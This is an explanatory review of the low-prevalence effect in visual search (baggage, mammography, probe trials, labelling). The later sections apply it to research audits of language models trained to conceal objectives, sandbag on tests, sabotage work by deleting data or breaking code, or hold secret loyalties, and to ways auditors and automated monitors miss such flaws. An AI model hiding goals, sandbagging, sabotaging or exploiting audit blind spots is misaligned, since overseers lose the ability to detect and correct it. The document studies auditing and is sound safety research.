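The most effective remedy was to interrupt the search with short bursts of images in which targets were common. People practised on 300 luggage images, half of which contained a target. They then judged 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images at 50% prevalence with feedback. Their miss rate was no higher for rare targets than for common ones, but they made more false alarms. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts lowered their criterion for reporting a target without improving their ability to recognise weapons.

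The bursts made the task 40% longer and raised the number of targets from 20 to 220, which brought overall prevalence to about 16%. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people used the bursts to estimate how common targets were, because they received feedback only during the bursts. Chen and Howe expect the benefit of a burst to wear off within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to repeat the bursts often.

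Researchers have also tried bursts with the cytologists and new airport screeners described earlier. Both groups became more willing to report a target during the burst and stayed that way when targets became rare again. According to Chen and Howe, both groups' d′ also rose. Bursts may therefore help professionals more than volunteers, but a burst with feedback also gives practice, which could raise d′ at any prevalence.

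### Known targets mixed into the search

Long bursts take people away from their real work, so Mark Becker and three other psychologists tried spreading known targets through the search instead. Their 2026 paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, reports four experiments. In the first, 102 students searched for a T among 12 L-like shapes. Each student judged two blocks of 250 displays at 10% prevalence without feedback, one of which had 50 extra displays added. For about half of the students, the extra displays formed a single burst at 50% prevalence. For the others, they were probe trials, which all contained a T and were scattered at random through the block. After each extra display, the students learned whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked the letter if it had.

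The students found more of the real targets when the block included extra displays, and probes worked about as well as a burst. They also took longer to answer "absent" (2.99 seconds compared with 2.76). The false alarm rate on target-free displays was below 2.2% in every condition, and the extra displays did not reliably change it.

#### Only the planted kind gains

The second experiment tested whether probes help people find targets of a different kind. The 160 students looked for a T and an O at the same time, among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 15 of 150 real displays. The researchers added 50 probes and varied how many contained each letter. For some students, every probe contained the same letter. For others, the split was 80 to 20 or 50 to 50.

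The table shows the change in the hit rate on real targets, in standard deviations. The middle column gives the share of all displays, including probes, that contained the letter. Without probes, this share was 10% for each letter.

| Share of probes containing the letter | Share of all displays containing it | Change in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16 (not reliable) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
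| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The probes did not help people find a letter that never appeared in them. The data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.4 standard deviations and rule out a gain of more than about 0.1. This would be expected if people track how common each kind of target is, because adding 50 displays without the letter made it slightly rarer. If people had simply searched more thoroughly, they should have found more of both letters.

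The fourth experiment tested whether the probes work without feedback. Four-fifths of the probes contained one letter and one-fifth contained the other. About half of the 81 students were told the answer after each probe. The rest were not, so they could not tell a probe from a real display. Averaged over both groups, the hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently probed letter. For the rarely probed letter, it went from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change that could be due to chance.

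Probes without feedback still improved detection of the frequently probed letter. The researchers conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common, but they still recommend feedback because people who get none miss about 30% of the probes, and a missed probe cannot make targets seem more common. Students who received feedback also found more targets overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. Those figures include the block without probes, in which nobody received feedback, so part of the advantage may have come from differences between the two groups. With feedback, detection of the rarely probed letter also seemed to improve, but only by a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one.

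#### Whether people saw more or said yes more often

The students' hits rose while their false alarms barely changed, which the researchers take as a sign that probes improve discriminability. The small change in false alarms is weak evidence because they were so rare to begin with. If students initially made false alarms on 1% of target-free displays and d′ stayed the same, a rise in hits from 70.5% to 78.9% would raise false alarms only to about 2%. That is roughly one more false alarm per person in the 120 target-free displays, which would be easy to overlook. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or the criterion.

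The third experiment provides better evidence because it recorded eye movements. In it, 32 students searched for a T or an O among 24 items. One letter again appeared as a probe four times as often as the other. Hits on the real targets rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them, but the students did not search for longer. With or without probes, they took about seven seconds and looked at about 17 of the 24 items before correctly answering "absent".

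The probes did affect which items people looked at first. If most probes contained an O, the first dozen or so looks at a target-free display went more often to Qs than to Ls. The order matters because people leave about seven items unexamined. Suppose a display has 12 round items and 12 straight ones, and someone looks at ten of the round ones and seven of the straight ones. They would look at an O 83% of the time, but at a T only 58% of the time.

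The misses also suggest that guidance improved. Search errors, in which students never looked at the target, fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of displays with a target, accounting for 5.3 points of the 7.6-point drop in misses. Identification errors did not change reliably, so there is no sign that students became more willing to accept an item as a target once they had looked at it. People who look at the right items sooner can find more targets without making more false alarms, so the eye movements make a real rise in d′ plausible.

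Probes may still make people search longer in some tasks, since "absent" answers slowed in the three experiments without an eye tracker. Students may have searched more carefully in the third experiment because they knew someone was recording their eyes.

#### How similar the planted targets must be

The researchers chose letters with no features in common, since a T has only straight lines and an O is a curve. Real targets may share more features. In the 2007 experiment, the bursts contained different guns and knives from the rest of the search, and people still benefited. The researchers think a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might lead people to search for weapons in general, but nobody has shown that it does. For threat image projection, which already adds pictures of weapons to airport X-ray images, they conclude that the choice of pictures and how often each appears could affect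 how many real threats screeners find.

Probes make it possible to measure how often searchers find targets, but they also distort that measurement. In the fourth experiment, students searching with probes found 79% of the real targets of the kind often planted as probes and 70% of the kind rarely planted. Measuring only the often-planted kind would have overestimated how well students found the other, partly because the planting had widened the gap.

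### Catch trials instead of a second reader

Chen and Howe wanted to improve breast screening without adding to radiologists' work. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if the first two disagree. Chen and Howe proposed using one reader per mammogram and spending the time saved on catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target and come with feedback. They tested the proposal with students in two experiments.

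Seven pairs of students double-screened noisy images, 4% of which contained a target. With catch trials, one student searched each real image, and the added images raised prevalence to 44%, which takes about 70 catch trials for every 100 real images. The students knew why the images had been added, because radiologists would also have to know. Other students reviewed disputed or reported images.

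The target was a T in the first experiment and a blurred disc resembling a malignant tumour in the second. The table shows the odds, estimated by repeatedly resampling the data, that each measure was higher with catch trials than with double screening.

| Measure | Letters | Simulated tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| False alarm rate | 6 to 1 | More than 1,000 to 1 |
| d′ | 3 to 1 | Slightly worse than even |

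The criterion was probably lower with catch trials in both experiments, with odds of about 11 to 1. There was weak evidence of a higher d′ for letters and none for simulated tumours. The false alarm rate for the tumours almost tripled, to about 20%. Among 1,000 healthy women, that would mean roughly 130 more needless recalls. Chen and Howe considered this too many and advised against a clinical trial.

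Their experiments compared one reader with catch trials to two readers without them. The single reader probably found more targets and told targets from non-targets about as well, so the result is less discouraging for catch trials than it sounds. The experiments do not show whether a single reader does better with catch trials than without them, which is the comparison Becker and his co-authors made. The two papers also used images of different difficulty. A T among Ls is easy to identify once someone looks at it, so better guidance can add hits with few extra false alarms. A faint blur may still be ambiguous after a long look, and then readers can only report more tumours by accepting weaker evidence.

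### Choosing the most suspicious item

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) removed the option of answering that there was no target, which is the answer that counts as a miss when a target is present. They instead asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not it contained one. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, the low-prevalence effect was strong under ordinary instructions and undetectable with this "similarity search". When a target was present, people often picked it.

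The method needs no training, but it produces a false alarm in every display without a target. At 1% prevalence, at least 99 of every 100 items people picked would be harmless. This error rate might be acceptable if a cheap and accurate test could check each item, but not at an airport, where every bag would need a search.

Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this problem in 2025 by adding a second question. People first picked the item most similar to the target and then said whether it was a target. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the low-prevalence effect reappeared in the second answer.

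The first step of similarity search makes people choose an item in every display, so they cannot simply give up, and they have no criterion to raise. Once they had to answer yes or no, they could again reject a target they had already picked out, which fits a stricter judgement of each item better than early quitting. Similarity search is no evidence that d′ rises, because it avoids the criterion by postponing a decision that someone still has to make.

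### Rewards, false feedback and motivation

In theory, a large enough reward for finding a rare target should cancel the effect of its rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested this with three targets that made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the targets shown. One group of 36 people earned one point for finding the most common target, two for the next and seven for the rarest. Another group of 36 earned two points for finding any target. Nobody earned points for answers that took longer than a second.

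For the first group, the rarest and the most common target were worth the same on average, because 10% of seven points equals 70% of one point. People who went purely by expected points should have looked equally hard for both, but the group still missed the rarest target most often. The difference in misses between the two targets was smaller than in the group with equal rewards (p = 0.019), so the reward reduced the effect without removing it. However, the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, and it is impossible to tell from misses alone whether d′ rose. In earlier experiments, Navalpakkam and colleagues found that higher payoffs restored detection of rare targets, but two other teams reported contradictory results.

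Employers could also try to reduce misses by making searchers worry about them. In 2012, Schwark and colleagues had people search displays for letters and, on 20% of the displays without a target, falsely told them they had missed one. People then missed fewer real targets but made more false alarms. They also earned and lost points, so the false feedback may not have caused these changes alone.

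In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tested feedback without points. They pasted a cancerous mass into 20 of 500 mammograms and asked volunteers without medical training to judge the full set. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. Another group read that they were doing better than average, which had no detectable effect. A second experiment added the false claim that participants were also making three times as many false alarms as others.

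The other three experiments tested motivation. In two, people signed a pledge to search as well as they could before looking for either letters or cancers. In the third, people read a passage about the harm wrong diagnoses do and the lives better screening might save. The table shows how much each group differed from a control group, in standard deviations, with a dash where there was no reliable difference. Every group had 20 people.

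| What people read or signed | Misses | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You miss too many cancers" | −1.63 | +1.29 | – | −1.97 |
| "You make too many errors of both kinds" | – | +1.03 | – | −1.11 |
| Pledge, letter search | −0.79 | – | +1.05 | – |
| Pledge, cancer search | – | – | – | – |
| Medical importance of the task | −0.87 | – | – | −0.69 |

False criticism shifted the criterion but had no detectable effect on d′. In the second experiment, people who read that they were raising too many false alarms went on to raise more, and their misses did not reliably fall. False feedback would probably also be hard to use in a workplace, where people would eventually compare notes or check the records.

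The pledge raised d′ in the letter search, perhaps because people had little other reason to care about finding a T. It made no difference to the cancer search, perhaps because people already took that task seriously or because the images were harder. Stressing the medical importance gave the most useful result for cancers, with fewer misses and no detectable rise in false alarms. But a lower criterion must produce more false alarms if d′ is constant, so either false alarms rose too little to detect with 20 people per group, or d′ improved slightly.

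All five experiments kept prevalence at 4%, so they cannot show whether motivation counteracts the effect of rarity or improves search at any prevalence. Filming people improved search at any prevalence. The distinction may not matter to an employer who wants fewer misses. Radiologists already know that missed cancers kill people, though, so reminding them may help little.

### Computer cues and better searchers

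Software that marks suspicious areas can improve d′ because it gives the searcher information as well as a reason to say yes. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises several experiments by Kunar and others in which accurate cues of this kind reduced the low-prevalence effect. When the cues were wrong, people relied on them too much and missed more cancers. How much people relied on the cues also depended on what they had been told about the software.

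Software that marks possible cancers can raise a reader's overall hit rate while making the reader more likely to miss the cancers it leaves unmarked. Suppose a reader finds 70% of cancers without help. The software marks 90% of cancers, and the reader then finds 85% of the marked ones but only 40% of the others. The overall hit rate rises to about 81%, but the reader now misses 60% of the unmarked cancers. The number of false alarms the software adds depends on how many healthy areas it marks and how readily the reader dismisses those marks.

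Another approach is to choose people who are less prone to the effect. Peltier and Becker found that individual differences predict how well people search for rare targets. In 2024, Goodhew and Edwards found a smaller effect in older adults, who searched for longer before giving up. Choosing such people should reduce search errors without requiring a lower criterion for each item, but searches should also take longer. This approach requires a test that predicts performance at work, though, and the test scores of the American radiologists in Miglioretti and colleagues' study hardly predicted their hit rates in the clinic.

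### Labelling rare cells

Companies that train image-recognition software pay many people to label pictures, and often mix in pictures with known labels to check and train them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of known pictures could reduce misses. The usual safeguard is to collect several labels for each picture and take the majority, which fails if most people make the same mistake. They reanalysed earlier experiments in which students looked for cancerous blast cells among other white blood cells. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51% of the blast cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

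The students in those experiments received no feedback during the main task, yet they missed more blast cells when the cells were rare. This differs from most results for single items without feedback, perhaps because the researchers had told the students how common blast cells were in each block.

The new experiment had 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. One-third of the images had known labels and came with feedback. The rest were the images to be labelled, and 20% of them showed blast cells. Epping and colleagues varied the share of blast cells among the known images. When that share was 20%, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled images, with a false alarm rate of 10 to 15%. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, as they would if their criterion had fallen.

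These conditions differed in more than feedback. Adding known blast cells raised their overall prevalence from 20% to 30%. Prizes also depended only on the known images, which people could not pick out in advance. Anyone who wanted to win therefore had good reason to act as though blast cells were more common than they were in the unlabelled images.

#### Correcting the labels afterwards

Half of the participants gave a probability that each cell was a blast cell instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues first corrected each person's probabilities using that person's answers to the known images. They then averaged nine people's estimates for each image and corrected the average in the same way:

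ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. The values of α and β come from the known images. For instance, if α is 2 and β is 1.7, an average of 30% becomes 50%, so every image that the group rated above 30% now counts as a blast cell.

When 20% of the known images showed blast cells, the group's corrected labels missed about 9% of the blast cells and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. Nine ordinary yes-or-no votes missed 28%, with fewer false alarms. In 10,000 images with 2,000 blast cells, the correction would prevent about 380 misses and add at most about 240 false alarms.

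Correcting the average changes only the criterion, because it keeps the images in the same order of suspiciousness as long as α is positive. Before that step, the averaged estimates missed about 55% of the blast cells, because correcting each person's estimates separately had pushed most estimates too low. Nearly all of the missed blast cells were therefore already rated as more suspicious than most healthy cells, and the cut-off was in the wrong place.

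Unlike persuading people to change their criterion, moving the cut-off afterwards does not require anyone to search differently, and it lets the employer choose the balance of errors. But it requires ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, and enough known cases to estimate the correction. It also cannot recover a target that nobody looked at, which matters little for pictures of single cells but a great deal for suitcases and mammograms.

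Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases. One is for feedback and can contain as many targets as it takes to keep people alert to them. The other is for measuring performance and should have the same prevalence as the real work.

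## Audits of AI systems in which a flaw has been planted

In an audit of an AI system, people or software examine the system for behaviour that its developer does not want. Researchers test such audits by training a system to have a particular flaw and checking whether auditors find it. The auditors usually know, or can guess, that at least one of the systems they are examining has a flaw. If people find a larger share of targets when they expect them, these tests will overstate the share of flaws that an ordinary audit would find. Epping and colleagues advise matching the prevalence of test cases to that in real work, but researchers cannot do this for AI audits because nobody knows how many AI systems have a serious hidden flaw.

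### What the auditors knew and what they found

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a single language model (a system that generates text) and no clean models for comparison. They had trained the model to favour whatever reward models score highly, and to conceal this objective. A reward model is a second system that grades a language model's answers during training. For instance, the language model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong, because documents in its training data stated that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

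The researchers asked the teams to spend about a day looking for concerning behaviour in general, then about two days explaining one odd behaviour that the researchers would name. The teams did not know what the flaw was, but they had little reason to doubt that there was one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a blog post by Anthropic, which ran the work, describes the auditor as knowing that "there's something up with it".

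Three teams had access to the training data, and all three found the objective. The fastest took one researcher 90 minutes, and the other two took 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours, so knowing that a flaw exists does not guarantee finding it. Some teams also spent time on false leads. Two investigated why the model gave the current year as 2025, and others searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that it often cited. These leads were not false alarms about a sound system, because the exercise did not include one.

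Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI system as the auditor so they could repeat each audit many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They told the auditor to identify the planted behaviour. After a fixed amount of work, it had to give ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best of the added tools. These figures are hit rates with no matching false alarm rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour.

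For an Anthropic exercise in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated agent called Petri first tested all five. Sam Bowman, a co-author who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had to label each model as a saboteur or benign.

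Bowman labelled all five models correctly within the two hours allowed, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Petri's scores and reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. One of the benign models had given a misleading report while acting as a monitor, and Treutlein and colleagues note that a realistic audit would have followed up such warning signs.

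In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities during tests. To confuse the auditors, the three benign models could have distracting habits such as using double negatives or switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged one sandbagging model and all three benign ones, and had cleared the other sandbagging model. With another 80 person-hours and the ability to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if they had flagged none.

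| Exercise | Auditors' task | Flawed systems | Clean systems | Flaws found | Clean systems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Investigate concerning behaviour | 1 | 0 | By 3 of 4 teams | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Identify the planted behaviour | 56 | 0 | In 35.5 to 58.0% of runs, without added tools and with the best one | – |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Label each model as a saboteur or benign | 3 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
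| Taylor and colleagues, before training the models | Flag sandbagging models | 2 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The two exercises with clean models are too small to estimate error rates. In the long run, an auditor who clears two out of two clean models could still have a false alarm rate of up to 78%, and one who catches three out of three saboteurs could still miss up to 63% of them (the upper limits of one-sided 95% confidence intervals).

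The exercises also differ in the kind of flaw, the tools, the time and the auditors, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of prevalence. No published study appears to have varied the share of flawed systems while keeping everything else the same. The claim that auditors find more flaws when they know one is present is therefore untested, and the argument for it rests largely on studies of visual search.

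### Why these exercises may overstate the hit rate

An auditor who knows that a flaw exists cannot conclude that there is none, so they should keep searching when an ordinary auditor would write a clean report. Nobody has shown that auditors do this. The prediction rests on an analogy with similarity search, in which people had to pick the most suspicious item in every display and the low-prevalence effect became undetectable. The investigator in AuditBench was in a similar position because it had to name ten possible flaws whatever it had seen.

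An auditor who has ruled out three-quarters of a system is in the same position as the searcher who had checked nine of 12 items. If a flaw is equally likely to be in any part of the system, the chance that the remaining quarter contains one is about 0.25% when one system in 100 is flawed, about 5.9% when one in five is, and 100% when the auditor knows the system has a flaw.

In the saboteur exercise, Petri produced clear examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs, but its overall reports on two of them left these out because signs of milder misbehaviour in thousands of other transcripts obscured them. Bowman found the examples by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. An auditor who expected a sound model might have stopped at the overall report and missed them. This is speculation, since Bowman may read transcripts just as carefully in real audits.

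Knowing that flaws are common should also lower an auditor's criterion. Signal detection theory predicts this for any yes-or-no decision, but applying it to audits is again an inference. For an auditor with a d′ of 2 and equal payoffs, the best criterion rises from −0.2 when three systems in five are flawed to 2.3 when one in 100 is, and the miss rate rises from 11% to 90%.

Real auditors would probably shift much less, as the radiologists in the mammography study did. If every system is flawed, an auditor would be right to call each one flawed without examining it. Exercises without clean systems therefore test whether auditors can identify a flaw they know is there, not whether they can recognise that a system is flawed.

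A low criterion should also produce more false alarms. In the earlier experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, one group judged blood cells at 90% prevalence. The average person in that group wrongly reported more than half of the healthy cells as cancerous, and a majority vote wrongly reported even more. If auditors behave similarly, combining their votes would not correct a shared bias. The auditors who flagged all three benign models in the sandbagging exercise may have had too low a criterion, but the models' distracting behaviour would explain the result equally well.

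Probe trials helped students find the letter that the researchers often planted, but not a letter they never planted. Auditors who practise on planted flaws may likewise get better at finding the kinds that researchers like to plant, but no better at finding others.

AuditBench offers some evidence of such a trade-off, though its investigator was an AI. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had summaries of Petri's conversations with each model, and in 17 without them. But it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. Its overall success rate fell slightly with the summaries, from 35.5% to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Petri's standard scenarios cover a narrow range of behaviour, mostly opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. They also developed their tools on 12 models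 that covered six of the 14 planted behaviours, so the tools may work better on those six.

Instructions written by someone who knows the planted flaw can point auditors towards it without naming it, a hint that auditors of real systems do not get. The instructions from Marks and colleagues mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviour, and the researcher who won in 90 minutes used those words in a test sentence about an AI model. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, to see which concepts the sentence activated. One of them led to the documents about reward models. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning ranked one of those documents 20th.

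### Reasons to doubt the argument

Most of the searches behind this argument lasted seconds, whereas audits last hours or days. Hasty key presses can hardly explain why a team misses a flaw after 160 person-hours. Early quitting may also matter less, because auditors have time to reconsider. But the experiments with virtual cubes showed that a thorough search does not necessarily remove the effect. Auditors must still decide when to stop, since they cannot examine everything a language model might write. It is not known whether they stop earlier when they expect no flaw.

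Audits also involve fewer repetitions and less feedback than visual search experiments. Searchers learned the prevalence over dozens of trials, but an auditor may examine only a few systems and learn of a missed flaw much later, if ever. In experiments without feedback, the low-prevalence effect was often smaller or absent. Expectations alone made radiologists search longer but did not reliably change their accuracy. Auditors who know that a flaw exists might therefore spend more time on a system without finding much more.

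This objection is weaker if each audit consists of many small searches. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts for the saboteur exercise, and two of the saboteurs showed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of their responses in one set of ordinary coding tasks. Someone who reads such transcripts one after another is in much the same position as a screener who examines thousands of bags. The auditor can learn from experience that incriminating transcripts are rare, and may start to skim. But they are also rare in exercises with planted flaws, so the measured hit rate already includes any misses caused by skimming. The exercise would differ from an ordinary audit only in the auditor's belief that there must be something to find.

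Auditors of real systems may also have more at stake than those in an exercise, because a miss could lead to the release of a dangerous system and not just a lower score. That should lower their criterion for reporting a flaw, which could partly or fully offset the effect of rarity. But a false alarm in a real audit may delay a product and start an argument with its developers. If auditors themselves face those consequences, higher stakes could make them more reluctant to report a flaw.

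The difficulty of finding the flaw could matter more than auditors' expectations. Marks and colleagues made the task harder by training their model to hide its objective, but they also made it easier by giving three teams training data that included documents describing the relevant behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to evade detection, and they expect models that only do subtly poor work to be much harder to catch. Even if expectations have no effect, the hit rate from either exercise could overstate or understate how often auditors would find real flaws.

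A planted flaw may also be weaker than its designers intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against Qwen3-14B, a model without planted behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and the confidence interval for the difference between its rate and Qwen3-14B's had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The other six may still have had a weaker form of their planted behaviour, but it would be harder to find than the documentation suggests, so a hit rate that included these models would understate how well auditors find flaws of the documented strength. The 35.5% and 58.0% success rates come from larger models, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the same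 model without the extra training.

### People and models checking AI drafts

The closest evidence comes from reviews of single documents written by an AI system. These reviews are shorter than audits and concern mistakes rather than hidden objectives, but the reviewer still has to find a flaw in the system's output.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately correct them, a miss rate of 65 to 75%. Physicians submitted 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits.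 In the remaining misses, they changed the draft but did not fix the problem.

Rarity is probably not the main cause of these misses, because 22% of the drafts contained an error, a far larger share than in the low-prevalence tests of cytologists. Trust in the drafts may explain the misses better, since 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The study did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have missed more errors if errors had been rarer, or fewer if they had known that some drafts were faulty.

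An October 2026 experiment (Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*) varied what the reviewer expected, but the reviewer was an AI model. It was asked to check AI-drafted briefs, each with nine financial figures, at most one of them wrong. The reviewer could look up lines of the companies' accounts, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost. With those values, checking everything is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

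When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this calculation. At 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of the briefs. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% or more, in all of them. It rarely checked only part of a brief.

Lijo then kept the error rate at 30% and told the reviewer in some runs that it was 3%:

| What the reviewer was told | Briefs in which it checked nothing | Briefs with an error it missed |
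|---|---|---|
| 30%, the true rate | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| 3%, with a warning to treat such claims as unverified | 26 of 40 or more | 7 of 40 |

The reviewer missed an error in 9 of the 40 briefs (22.5%), but only 12 briefs contained one, so the false information raised the miss rate from zero to 75%. The warning made little difference. In 26 briefs the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

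All the missed errors were search errors, because the reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error. In terms of the two-threshold model, the false information lowered the quitting threshold and left the judgement of each figure unchanged. The reviewer was following prices in its instructions, which made skipping the check the right decision at a 3% error rate, so the result does not establish that an AI auditor would search more thoroughly if told that a system was flawed. Lijo notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people or about the low-prevalence effect. The comparison changed what the reviewer was told and kept the true rate constant, and the runs at truthful low rates contained almost no errors to miss.

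Telling an AI reviewer to be more suspicious may not make it better at distinguishing good work from bad. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on clinical notes in which the researchers had deleted, added or changed a fact. The reviewers scored the faulty note below the correct version in 79 to 94% of pairs with an added or changed fact, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with a missing one. Guessing would give 50%. Much like a shift in criterion, rewording the instructions made reviewers flag more or fewer notes without making them usefully better at detecting omissions.

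Detection improved when the reviewer listed the facts from the consultation and looked for each one in the note. A version with a separate step for each fact found 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a 2.7% false alarm rate. A single-prompt version found 36.9%, with a 6.2% false alarm rate. Both versions had a d′ of about 1.2, so the single-prompt version found more omissions mainly because it had a lower criterion. Fox and colleagues add that the physicians who checked messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness with omissions may be specific to AI reviewers.

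### What a clean result shows

An inflated hit rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems awaiting an audit have a serious flaw, and that auditors make errors as often as the radiologists in the mammography study. The table shows the results for the radiologists' laboratory error rates (12% misses and 27% false alarms) and their clinic rates (30% misses and 20% false alarms).

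| | Error rates from the laboratory | Error rates from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems that pass | 24 | 60 |
| Sound systems that pass | 584 | 640 |
| Chance that a system that passes is flawed | 3.9% | 8.6% |
| Chance that a system the auditors flag is flawed | 45% | 47% |

A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw in both cases, but a developer who used the laboratory rates when the clinic rates applied would underestimate the remaining risk by more than half. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is nearly the same with either set of rates, because the clinic's lower hit rate and lower false alarm rate almost cancel out.

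These figures illustrate the calculation and do not estimate the risk for any AI system. Nobody has measured comparable error rates for audits, and the two sets of rates for radiologists may differ for reasons other than prevalence. The clinic rates also come from a setting where only about 1% of cases had cancer. Auditors who believed that one system in five was flawed would probably be less reluctant to report a flaw. Even if they behaved like radiologists, then, the chance that a system is flawed after a clean result might lie between 3.9% and 8.6%.

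The calculation also requires a false alarm rate, which an exercise without sound systems cannot provide. Suppose an auditor finds 58% of flaws, the best success rate in AuditBench, and 20% of systems are again flawed. If the auditor never flags a sound system, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 9.5%. If the auditor flags half of the sound systems, the chance is 17%. If the auditor flags 58% of them, the same rate as for flawed systems, the chance remains 20%.
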